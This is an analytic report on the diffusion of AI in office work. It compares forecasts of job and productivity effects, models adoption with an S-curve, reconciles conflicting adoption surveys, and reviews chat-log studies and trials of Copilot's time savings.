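# How Fast AI Will Be Adopted in Office Work, and How Long It Takes to Learn to Use It Well

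## The question and the steps from access to productivity

Language models are programs that write text, code and analysis in response to instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made them famous, appeared in late 2022. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites earlier surveys which found that workers have adopted such tools faster than any previous technology. Effects on output are much harder to find. ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* reports on a US National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives in four rich countries. About 69% of the businesses used AI in some way, but 89% of the executives had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

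How long will that gap last, and what fills it? Economists use "diffusion" to mean both the spread of a technology across workers and firms and its deepening use within each of them. Many expect AI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity, useful in most industries and prompting further inventions in each. That label does little to narrow down how fast AI will spread, and published forecasts range from eighteen months to several decades.

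### The forecasts

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how his emphasis has shifted since then. In May 2026 Amodei said that when 90% of a job is automated, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get perhaps ten times as much done. A month later he was warning again that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he had seen no significant effect on the US labour market so far and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei's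 forecast runs to May 2030, so it is too early to judge.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter timeline in February 2026. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work of people who sit at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the full quotation. Angelo (2026) reported it on 13 February in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, so the 18 months would end in August 2027. In June Suleyman insisted that he had meant tasks and not jobs. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treats this as a retreat. His February statement did say "tasks", though a listener could easily have missed the distinction.

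Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects far less. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that he estimates AI will add about 0.55% over a decade to total factor productivity, which is output relative to measured labour and capital combined. With that gain, the labour and equipment that produce 100 units of output today would produce 100.55 units in ten years. His estimate for GDP is larger, at 1% to 1.5%.

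Inc. Russia explains the simple calculation behind these numbers, drawing on an essay that Acemoglu published in July 2026. He thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate the simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy. Because electricity and computers spread slowly, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that 20% within ten years, or 5% of all work. He calls this a rough estimate.

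In the same month he gave a higher figure, telling Guggenheim (2026) for *AI & Tech Brief* that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. He also said that the acceleration of the past year had surprised him. The two figures are not quite consistent, because 10% is more than he thinks firms will automate but less than he thinks AI will be able to do. He still found Amodei's claim unrealistic, although the version he rejected ("within a couple of years") is stronger than what Amodei said in 2025.

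The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the longest timeline. They regard AI as a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread through the economy at roughly the pace of earlier ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

### Different questions under one heading

Much of this spread comes from people forecasting different quantities. Suleyman spoke of human-level performance, which concerns what models can do. In *A meeting a day keeps the robots away*, O'Connor points out that Suleyman left it unclear whether AI would have eliminated the work by his date or would only be capable of doing so. The difference is large. A model can pass the bar examination, but as Narayanan observes, lawyers don't spend their days answering examination questions. A good deal of office work also happens away from the screen.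 O'Connor cites a study of Norwegian workers in which meetings took up 12% of working hours.

Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage of a technology's life. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure the models. Experiments on how much a tool helps its users measure the products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators show how whole organisations adapt. These measures can all be correct and still seem very inconsistent. By the estimates he presents, about 40% of US adults use generative AI, yet it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and adds between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points to labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The productivity figures are a quarter of the figures for hours because the calculation in effect assumes that an hour with the tool yields about a quarter more than an hour without it, and multiplies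 that gain by the share of hours in which people use it.

So Suleyman's forecast about capabilities in 2027 and Acemoglu's about output in the mid-2030s could both be right. Suleyman seems comfortable with that. In October 2026 he shared Acemoglu's 5% figure with his followers while promoting the Microsoft AI magazine that had printed the essay, according to Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'*.

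Amodei's and Acemoglu's forecasts are harder to reconcile, but they too seem further apart than they are because they use different units. If entry-level office jobs made up a tenth of all work (an invented share), losing half of them would remove 5% of work, which is Acemoglu's number. The two still disagree about timing, how narrowly the losses will fall, and whether displaced workers will find other work. Unemployment would reach 10% to 20% only if a great many of them did not.

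### Six steps, in one claims office

Six steps separate a model that can do a task from an economy that produces more: access, regular use, individual skill, the removal of bottlenecks, reorganisation and measured output. An invented insurance office illustrates them. The office has 100 claims handlers, who each work 40 hours a week. A claim takes four hours, two for reading the file and drafting letters, and two for telephone calls and deciding what to pay. The office closes 1,000 claims a week and has a backlog.

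In January, the insurer buys a chatbot licence for every handler, after months of argument between the security staff and the lawyers. Access is now 100%, but nothing else has changed.

By June, sixty handlers have tried the chatbot at least once, and thirty use it on most days. From here on, adoption means the first regular use of a technology by a worker or firm, so the office's adoption rate is 30%. The survey question "have you ever used AI at work?" would give 60%, and a software vendor's count of licences would give 100%. An adoption figure therefore means little unless we know whose use it covers, how often they use the tool, and how the survey question was worded. Results from real surveys vary in the same way. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Where employers encouraged chatbots and also supplied their own tools and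 training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% did so daily.

Intensity of use, or how much an adopter uses the technology, is another separate measure. If the thirty regular users in the claims office each spend five hours a week with the chatbot, they use it for 150 of the office's 4,000 weekly hours, or just under 4%.

At first even the regulars gain little, because checking a summary takes about as long as writing one. Over some months they learn that the model handles police reports well but garbles handwritten repair estimates, so they stop giving it the estimates. This is learning-by-doing, which means improvement through practice rather than through a better tool or instruction. A skilled user does the reading and drafting in one hour instead of two, so a claim takes three hours of a handler's time. If the thirty regulars reach that level, the office can prepare 1,100 claims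 a week, and if all hundred handlers do, it can prepare about 1,330, a third more than before.

The handlers' output has risen by 33%, but the office closes only 5% more claims because a senior adjuster must sign off every payment, and the seniors can review only 1,050 claims a week between them. They are now the bottleneck, the slowest step in a process, which limits the output of the whole. Claims awaiting their review are piling up. The insurer can remove this bottleneck by letting handlers settle small claims without a senior's signature, but someone has to work out the threshold, persuade the compliance department and watch for fraud.

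Changing the signature rule repairs only one step, whereas reorganisation changes which steps exist and who does them. The insurer might move handlers to disputed cases and give simple windscreen claims to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. For that it needs cleaner data, a link to the payment system, new procedures and retrained staff. Economists call such spending complementary investment, because the technology yields little without it. Much of this investment creates intangible capital, which means lasting non-physical assets such as software, know-how and ways of organising work.

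While the project runs, claims handlers spend time in training and may well process fewer claims per hour. The productivity J-curve is a fall in measured productivity during the investment, followed by a rise.

The gain must then show up in measured productivity, which does not happen automatically. At first the office can close 1,330 claims a week by working through its backlog. After that it can close only as many claims as customers file, and the chatbot does not increase that number. If 1,000 claims come in each week, the work takes 3,000 hours instead of 4,000. Labour productivity rises by a third only if the insurer cuts the hours it pays for or fills the spare hours with other work that counts as output. If the handlers instead spend that time on longer calls with distressed customers, the service improves but claims per hour stay the same. This is plausible, since 85% of the Danish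 chatbot users reported using the time they saved for other job tasks, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Total factor productivity is harder to raise, because it also counts the new software and equipment as inputs.

The steps overlap, and some handlers will be skilled before others have logged in. But faster progress at one step does not speed up the next. A better model might halve the time it takes to learn the tool without changing the signature rule. The forecasts also concern different points in this sequence. Suleyman's is about what models can do, which comes before the first step, since a model can be capable of an office's work even if the office has never bought it. Acemoglu's concerns the last step. Amodei's concerns employment, which depends on how firms reorganise and what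 they then do with workers whose hours they no longer need.

### The S-curve

Across many firms, diffusion usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. The simplest formula for it is the logistic function:

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of the ceiling that the technology has reached at time t, in years. The constant t0 is the time when it reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. The ceiling can be below 100%. If only 80% of insurers will ever have a use for the chatbot, F = 0.5 means that 40% of insurers have it.

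The main part of the climb, from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, takes about 4.4/r years. Rearranging the formula gives F/(1 − F) = e^(r(t − t0)). At 10% of the ceiling the left-hand side is 1/9, so t = t0 − (ln 9)/r. At 90% it is 9, so t = t0 + (ln 9)/r. The difference is 2(ln 9)/r, or about 4.4/r. The climb takes nearly nine years with r = 0.5, a little over four with r = 1, and almost eighteen with r = 0.25.

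At r = 0.5, the slow start from 1% to 10% of the ceiling also takes almost five years, so a small early share is poor evidence of whether a technology will stay small. Far below the ceiling, the curve looks almost exponential, so a forecaster with only the first few years of data can fit a ceiling of 30% about as well as one of 90%.

Each step can have its own curve. In a hypothetical example, if licences spread through the insurance industry at r = 1.5 and reorganisation at r = 0.3, licences would take about three years to spread and reorganisation nearly fifteen. A cheaper or more reliable model can also raise r partway through adoption.

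### Two meanings of slow takeoff

This report calls a long climb of this kind a slow takeoff, meaning that the economic effects of AI build up over many years, however fast the models improve. Writers on AI safety generally use the phrase for a gradual rise in the capabilities of AI systems, from roughly human level to far beyond it. Either can happen without the other. Models might improve very quickly while insurers spend a decade rewriting their procedures. Or capabilities might rise steadily with little effect until employers see the savings and replace staff en masse, almost overnight, as the 2025 Axios article describes.

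The meanings differ least if AI systems begin to do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). McCrory concedes that standard economic models then allow for explosive growth, though he does not expect it soon. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also names recursive self-improvement as a discontinuity that could make his framework no longer useful, but he maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

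## How fast use has spread among workers and firms

Regular use has the most data of the six steps. The US Census Bureau asks employers about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts one panel at a time, so each business gets the survey every twelve weeks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Only about one in ten replied in the winter of 2025–26, but that was still some 117,000 businesses.

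From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to 5.4% by February 2024. The share reached about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and 17.3% answered yes in the first survey with that wording. The share rose to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census data.

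The Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. The question now refers to "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, compares the three versions and asks whether the new wording will affect the answers. It seems to have made little difference so far, with results of 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys.

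### Why the surveys give different figures

Other surveys give very different numbers for the same country and the same few weeks. Allen (2026) compares three of them in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The table shows his figures and two more from the Census survey. "Generative AI" means only the AI systems that produce text, images or code.

| US figure, around November 2025 | Whose use | What counted as use |
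|---|---|---|
| about 10% | Firms | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks |
| 18% | Firms | AI in any business function, last two weeks |
| 32% | Firms, weighted by number of employees | AI in any business function, last two weeks |
| 12% | Workers | Generative AI for the job, daily last week |
| 35% | Workers | Generative AI for the job, at least once last week |
| 41% | Workers | Generative AI for the job, any current use |
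| 54% | Firms, weighted by employees, executives answering | Language models |
| 78% | Firms, weighted by employees, executives answering | AI of any kind |

The increase from 10% to 18% comes almost entirely from a change in the question's wording. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) explains that the old question left out marketing, administration and finance. Among European firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales.

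Even the broader question may miss many firms that use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, shows firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether they use any of them. On average, five times as many European firms report using AI for any purpose as report using it in production. If American firms followed the European pattern, about 34% would have been using AI in early 2025, twice what the Bureau measured that November. The economists suspect that fewer firms report using AI when asked a single general question with a few examples than when shown a list. American firms might also use AI differently.

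An invented economy of ten firms shows how weighting changes adoption figures. Nine firms have 10 workers each and the tenth has 110. Only the large firm has adopted AI, and 40 of its workers use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 55% of workers are employed by a firm that has adopted it, and 20% of workers use it. Employment in the real American economy is more concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of the workforce. The effect of weighting also predates chatbots. In a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms, McElheran and colleagues (2024), in *A.I. Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI technologies, but just over 18% did when firms were weighted by employment.

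Weighting closes only part of the gap, raising the Census figure from 18% to 32%, compared with the executives' 78%. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works with the Bureau on these surveys, discusses the difference in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The 78% comes from roughly 1,000 firms. When he and his colleagues looked only at larger firms in the industries that use AI most, the Census data also gave 50% to 70%. So a small executive survey can give a high figure because of which firms it includes. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, as Allen points out. He treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many workers could have access to AI through their firm, which seems right. The 69% from the four-country executive survey in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) needs similar caution.

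Estimates of AI use among small businesses can vary widely depending on who is surveyed. The Census Bureau estimated that between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI in autumn 2026. A US Chamber of Commerce report put the share of small businesses at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Goldman Sachs found 86% among 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for entrepreneurs, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who sign up for a course on growing their business are not typical. Even among the graduates who used AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

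Estimates of use also depend on the period a survey asks about. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had ever used it for work, and 37.4% had used it for work in the previous week. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from early 2026 in which 50% of American employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. Gallup's daily figure had been 8% in mid-2025, so habitual use is rising quickly from a low base.

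### The comparison with computers and the internet

The claim that people have taken up generative AI faster than earlier technologies rests largely on a survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The paper measures adoption of each technology from the release of its first mass-market product, which for generative AI is ChatGPT. Within two years, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI (Delcid, Gao and Jeon, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years and personal computers 20% after three. A later version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's paper reports that 45% were using generative AI in late 2024.

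These figures include use at home. At work, Bick and his colleagues found that generative AI had spread about as fast as the personal computer, which is still quick but slower than people usually claim. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Haltiwanger notes that machine learning and language models had been in development for a couple of decades, though computers also existed long before they reached a mass market.

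Use has kept growing since then. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* has 61.8% of working-age adults using generative AI for some purpose in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who use it for their job rose from 33.3% to 45.2%, according to their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Work use fell to 31.0% at the end of 2024 and has risen every quarter since. Gallup shows a similar rise, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a recent fall, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

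One objection is that the comparison makes AI adoption look more significant than it is. In the 1980s, an employer had to buy a computer for a worker to use. A worker today can open a free chatbot in a browser, so the same adoption rate represents much less commitment. And if a survey counts everyone who has ever used AI, someone who tried it once counts as much as someone who depends on it.

The survey by Bick and his colleagues is unlikely to count many one-off users, because they ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", in the present tense. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* That is 87% of those who said they used it for work at all. Unlike the computer, generative AI did not require new equipment, which helps explain why it has spread so fast but does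 not mean the spread isn't real.

Generative AI assists only a small share of working hours, which weakens any inference from the number of users to economic effects. Workers had its help in 6.3% of all working hours in mid-2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, though both figures are above the range of 0.5% to 3.5% that Narayanan presents. If all these hours belong to people who used the tool in a given week, the average weekly user went from about 14.5% of their hours to 16%, or from just under six hours to about six and a half in a 40-hour week. On that assumption, most of the growth in assisted hours came from additional users, and only a little from heavier use by each. OpenAI's own records show steeper growth at its business customers, where the volume of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji,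 Holtz and colleagues, 2026).

### Use that the employer did not introduce

Workers can start using a chatbot without asking anyone because it needs no equipment. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) calls it informal adoption when workers take up a tool their employer has not introduced. In formal adoption, the employer introduces the tool, typically with training, supervision or redesigned tasks.

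A team that includes researchers at the German institute ZEW surveyed nearly 10,000 employees across the German economy between July and December 2024. About 64% used AI tools in their job, but only 20% used them frequently. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced the AI tool most important to them. By that measure, roughly 21% of all German employees were formal users and 43% were informal ones. Surveys of German establishments had found AI in between one in ten and one in four of them, so counting firms would have missed much of the use.

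The 64% is not comparable with the American figures for generative AI because the German researchers defined AI more broadly, as software or machines that independently do things that would normally require human intelligence. They included speech recognition, diagnostic tools and robots that work alongside people. Informal use was also not necessarily forbidden, since some of these employers may have known about the tools and not minded.

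Employees whose main AI tool came from their employer used AI more often, had more training and reported larger productivity gains. They were also supervised more by AI systems. But formal introduction did not increase the number of users, which depended mostly on workers' own skills. Arntz and her colleagues suggest that this could help explain why widespread use has had so little effect on productivity, because informal use is widespread but shallow, and the deeper formal use is less common. The survey results are consistent with this explanation, but they can't establish that providing a tool causes deeper use, since employers presumably buy tools first for the jobs where AI helps most.

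American researchers find a smaller gap between AI use by firms and by their workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, and that 18% of firms used it in a business function. Haltiwanger had expected a larger difference. Allen doubts that use hidden from managers still explains much of the disagreement between surveys.

The Bureau's figures may understate AI use, because a firm can report only the use that the person filling in the form knows about. About one respondent in ten tells the Bureau that they don't know whether the business uses AI. The firms that reported some use by workers employ 41% of the workforce, and in Bick and his colleagues' survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. If the firms' reports were accurate, practically everyone at the firms reporting use would have to use AI to match the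 workers' figure. The Bureau leaves out farms and self-employed people without employees, but that probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. Unless many workers exaggerated their use, quite a few probably use AI at firms that reported none.

### Which firms and workers lag

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026 and found AI in use at 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% of those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, size makes little difference. The lowest share is 21.1%, among firms with five to nine employees, and the share among firms with one to four is 23.3%. Part of the large firms' lead arises because a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. The slightly higher share among the smallest firms may partly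 reflect new firms, which tend to be very small and keen on AI.

Industry matters at least as much. In the two weeks to 3 May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was already 50% to 60% the previous winter. Hotels, restaurants, transport, warehousing and agricultural services are all below average. Offices in those industries may use AI more than the firm figures suggest, but the published data don't separate office work from other work.

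Worker surveys show the same division. According to Allen, 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI for their job in late 2025. In Korea, Suh and Oh compared workers with similar occupations, industries and incomes. Those in their twenties were still about 32 percentage points more likely to use AI than those in their fifties. Graduates of four-year colleges were about 13 points more likely to use it than people who had finished only high school, and men were about 7 points more likely than women. Income made no measurable difference once they had accounted for the other factors.

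American workers use AI more than European workers do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, trace an important share of this difference to the kinds of workers and firms in each country. Adoption is also closely tied to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. Some of that can change within a few years, because an employer can start encouraging AI use much sooner than an economy can change its mix of industries.

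### How long the climb might take

Two points from the Census series are enough for a rough forecast with the logistic formula. Take a rise from 18% of firms in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, about eight months, and suppose that every firm will use AI eventually, so that the ceiling is 100%. The ratio F/(1 − F) goes from 0.18/0.82, or 0.220, to 0.22/0.78, or 0.282. The natural logarithm of this ratio, which grows by r a year, rose by 0.25 in two-thirds of a year:

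r ≈ 0.25/0.667 ≈ 0.376

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/r years, which comes to roughly twelve.

The later surveys imply a shorter climb. Use among firms rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which gives r ≈ 0.50 and a climb of just under nine years. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI around the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033. Answers to the old question, about using AI to produce goods or services, rose from 3.7% to 10% in a little over two years, which also gives r ≈ 0.5. The same calculation gives about fifteen years for the share of workers who use generative AI for their job. That share is higher than the share of firms using AI, but by this measure it is not growing faster.

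These dates are unreliable because the pace has varied even within the past year. From November to early May the Census share rose by only 2.2 percentage points, and at that rate the climb would take about fourteen years. From May to early October it rose by 5.1 points, which would shorten the climb to about six years. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, concluded from the figures up to May that AI was not advancing very fast in the workplace. His conclusion was fair at the time but was out of date within five months.

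Firms' plans have been a decent guide to their AI use over short periods. Late in 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper that TechInformed reports. Since then, firms have adopted AI faster than they planned. Their answers in April implied that about 22% would be using it by the autumn, but the share the Bureau later measured was more than two points higher. Better models could speed up adoption again, and a recession or a run of expensive failures could slow it down.

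The 100% ceiling is just as doubtful. Bonney and colleagues found in their 2024 paper that when the Bureau first asked firms why they did not use AI, the most common reason was that it did not apply to their business. If only half of all firms ever have a use for AI, adoption is already almost halfway to the ceiling. The same two Census figures then give r ≈ 0.69, and the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about six and a half years but ends with 45% of firms using AI. Assuming a lower ceiling therefore makes diffusion look faster, but it reaches fewer firms. However, a florist who sees no use for AI today may still get it through an update to her accounting software.

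A firm needs to use AI only a little to count as a user. Any use in any function during a two-week period is enough, and 57% of the firms that counted as users last winter used AI in three functions or fewer.

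## What office workers use language models for and how much time they save

Adoption figures show little about what people do with language models at work. The companies that sell the tools know more because they have users' messages. OpenAI and Microsoft published large studies of these messages in 2026.

### What people type into the tools

Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. They looked at each customer six months after it adopted the product, so that they could compare customers at the same stage. Their sample covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, with job titles for many of the users. Software also sorted 8.7 million of the messages, from 973 of the organisations, into 60 kinds of task without any researcher reading them.

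In the week studied, more than half of active users worked on documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical work on computer systems. Large shares drafted messages, asked for an overview of a topic, looked up facts, or did research, planning and data analysis. The same few tasks, mainly writing, communication and pulling information together, are the most common in every industry and occupation. Finance staff also ask about accounts and tax, and engineers debug code. Some tasks, such as legal questions and market research, are common among users but account for few messages. One good answer about a contract clause may be worth more than twenty rewritten emails, so the number of messages is a poor guide to value.

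Use extends well beyond technical staff. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical workers make up about 11% of weekly users, and managers and directors of all kinds make up about 24%. Early-career workers and trainees are only 7% of users, but each sends eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Executives send fewer than average. These percentages are not adoption rates, because the researchers did not know how many managers or trainees each organisation employed.

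Old and new customers contributed about equally to the sevenfold rise in the volume of text between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025 increased their volume fourfold. If the June total is 1, they added 3 and newer customers added another 3. Use accelerated early in 2026 among both groups, probably because of something that affected them all at once, such as better models, and not just each firm's gradual progress. But the researchers measured volume in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces, so the total rises if a new model writes longer answers, even when nobody asks more questions.

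OpenAI has an interest in the findings. Three of the five researchers work there, and it paid the other two, who are academics, as contractors. The researchers acknowledge that the records don't measure productivity and leave out personal accounts and rival products. ChatGPT Enterprise customers are also unusually large. Among listed American companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees in 2024, while the median non-customer had 424.

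Microsoft's records give a similar picture of a different product. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, analysed about 5.5 million sessions with the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works alongside Word, Outlook and the company's other office programs. In a sample of 175,000 prompts from one week in February 2026, almost 60% either asked for information or asked Copilot to improve existing text. Rewriting and editing alone accounted for nearly a quarter of all prompts, whereas data analysis, including work in Excel, accounted for 1.5%. The mix differs by occupation:

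| Occupation | Improving text | Asking for information | Programming help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and advertising | 35% | 26% | 2% |
| Customer support | 32% | 29% | 2% |
| Human resources and administration | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Research and data analysis | 21% | 34% | 16% |
| Engineering and architecture | 19% | 39% | 10% |
| Software and IT | 17% | 37% | 20% |

Between June and September 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of prompts, and requests to improve text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Microsoft's researchers see this as a sign of a shift from search to more substantial work. That reading may be too generous, because the share of information requests can fall even if their number grows, and polishing a paragraph isn't obviously more substantial than finding the right clause in a company policy.

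### How much of the job this covers

Counts and his colleagues also compared Copilot use with the work people do in three industries, using the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work activities. In banking, 140 of 238 activities, including negotiating contracts, were missing from the Copilot records. The missing activities make up an estimated 37% of the work in banking, 47% in consulting and 57% in manufacturing, where much of the work is physical. Some activities may count as missing only because they were rare, since the researchers dropped any that made up less than 0.05% of use. The records also cover only the chat window, so they leave out uses such as clicking a button in Outlook to summarise a thread.

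All such figures depend heavily on the categories used. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) sorted more than 100,000 Copilot chats and found that 49% supported "cognitive work" such as analysis and problem-solving, while only 15% were for finding information. In the other Microsoft study, which used different categories, information requests made up more than 30% of prompts in each of the three industries. A request to compare two suppliers' prices could reasonably count as either cognitive work or finding information. A narrow category such as editing text leaves less room for interpretation than "cognitive work", which is also a more flattering label for the product.

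In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn that studies of chat records tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. Surveys that ask people about their own tasks avoid part of this problem. Their survey asked a national sample of American workers which of their job tasks they used generative AI for. For about 40% of tasks, at least one worker in five uses AI. The share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study (2026). People who do similar work also differ a good deal in how many tasks they use AI for. Measures of which work AI could in principle help with explain only about half of the variation between workers.

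*Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work* (Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues, 2025) surveyed staff at a large technology company, 216 in summer 2023 and 107 in autumn 2024. In 2023, only 11% of those who used language models for work had used them for more than one part of a workflow. In 2024, the most common uses were searching for information, learning about a topic and summarising, but nearly 70% wanted a model to carry out tasks for them in other software, such as filing expense reports or booking leave. The respondents were volunteers at a company that builds AI, so they were probably keener on the tools than most office workers.

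AI agents can now do some of what workers asked for. But in OpenAI's enterprise records up to March 2026, the vast majority of text still came from ordinary chatbot use rather than from Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work.

### From laboratory tasks to a working week

The first experiments on time savings timed people on set tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang did this for professional writing in 2023. Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, gave 310 people tasks such as finding information in emails, catching up on a missed meeting and writing marketing text. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents in a real workplace, though in a single occupation. The writing and customer-support studies both found that AI made people more productive, but they are now mainly of historical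 interest, partly because the models were much weaker. Office workers also have to work out every day which tasks suit the tool, and in a laboratory experiment the experimenter has already done this for them.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the best randomised trial of an office assistant. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery gave half of them a Copilot licence for six months, and they decided for themselves what to use it for. Microsoft, which employs three of the four economists, measured the results from its software's activity logs, so the findings don't depend on workers' memories.

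Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who won a Copilot licence spent an average of 1.3 hours less, including those who didn't use it. Among workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had won a licence, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email threads as before and gained almost four hours a week without email interruptions.

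The 3.6-hour figure rests on the strong assumption that the licence saved no time for people who used it only occasionally. The economists in effect divide the 1.3 hours by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users, which must have been about 36%. If occasional users also saved time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. A 2026 revision of the paper seems to handle this better. According to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the revision found a saving of about two hours, or 17%, for the 80% of licence holders who used the tool in the second half of the trial. The average saving for everyone with a licence is 1.4 hours, close to the earlier 1.3.

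The way the logs measure email time may also exaggerate the saving. An email session continues until fifteen minutes pass without the worker opening another message, so someone who opens one every ten minutes all morning appears to spend the whole morning on email. If she starts handling her email in one block, her recorded time drops sharply even if she reads no faster. Copilot users did consolidate their email in this way. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues' *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, looked only at time spent reading emails and found that Copilot users saved a little over half an hour a week. That measure leaves out time spent writing replies, so the true saving may well lie between the two figures.

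Copilot had less effect on other work. Workers used it most in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, but spent as much time in meetings as before. Regular users finished co-written documents about 25% sooner, in roughly nine days instead of twelve, but the number of documents they completed did not clearly change. Dillon and her colleagues suggest that workers can decide on their own to handle email differently, but need everyone's agreement to shorten meetings. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence.

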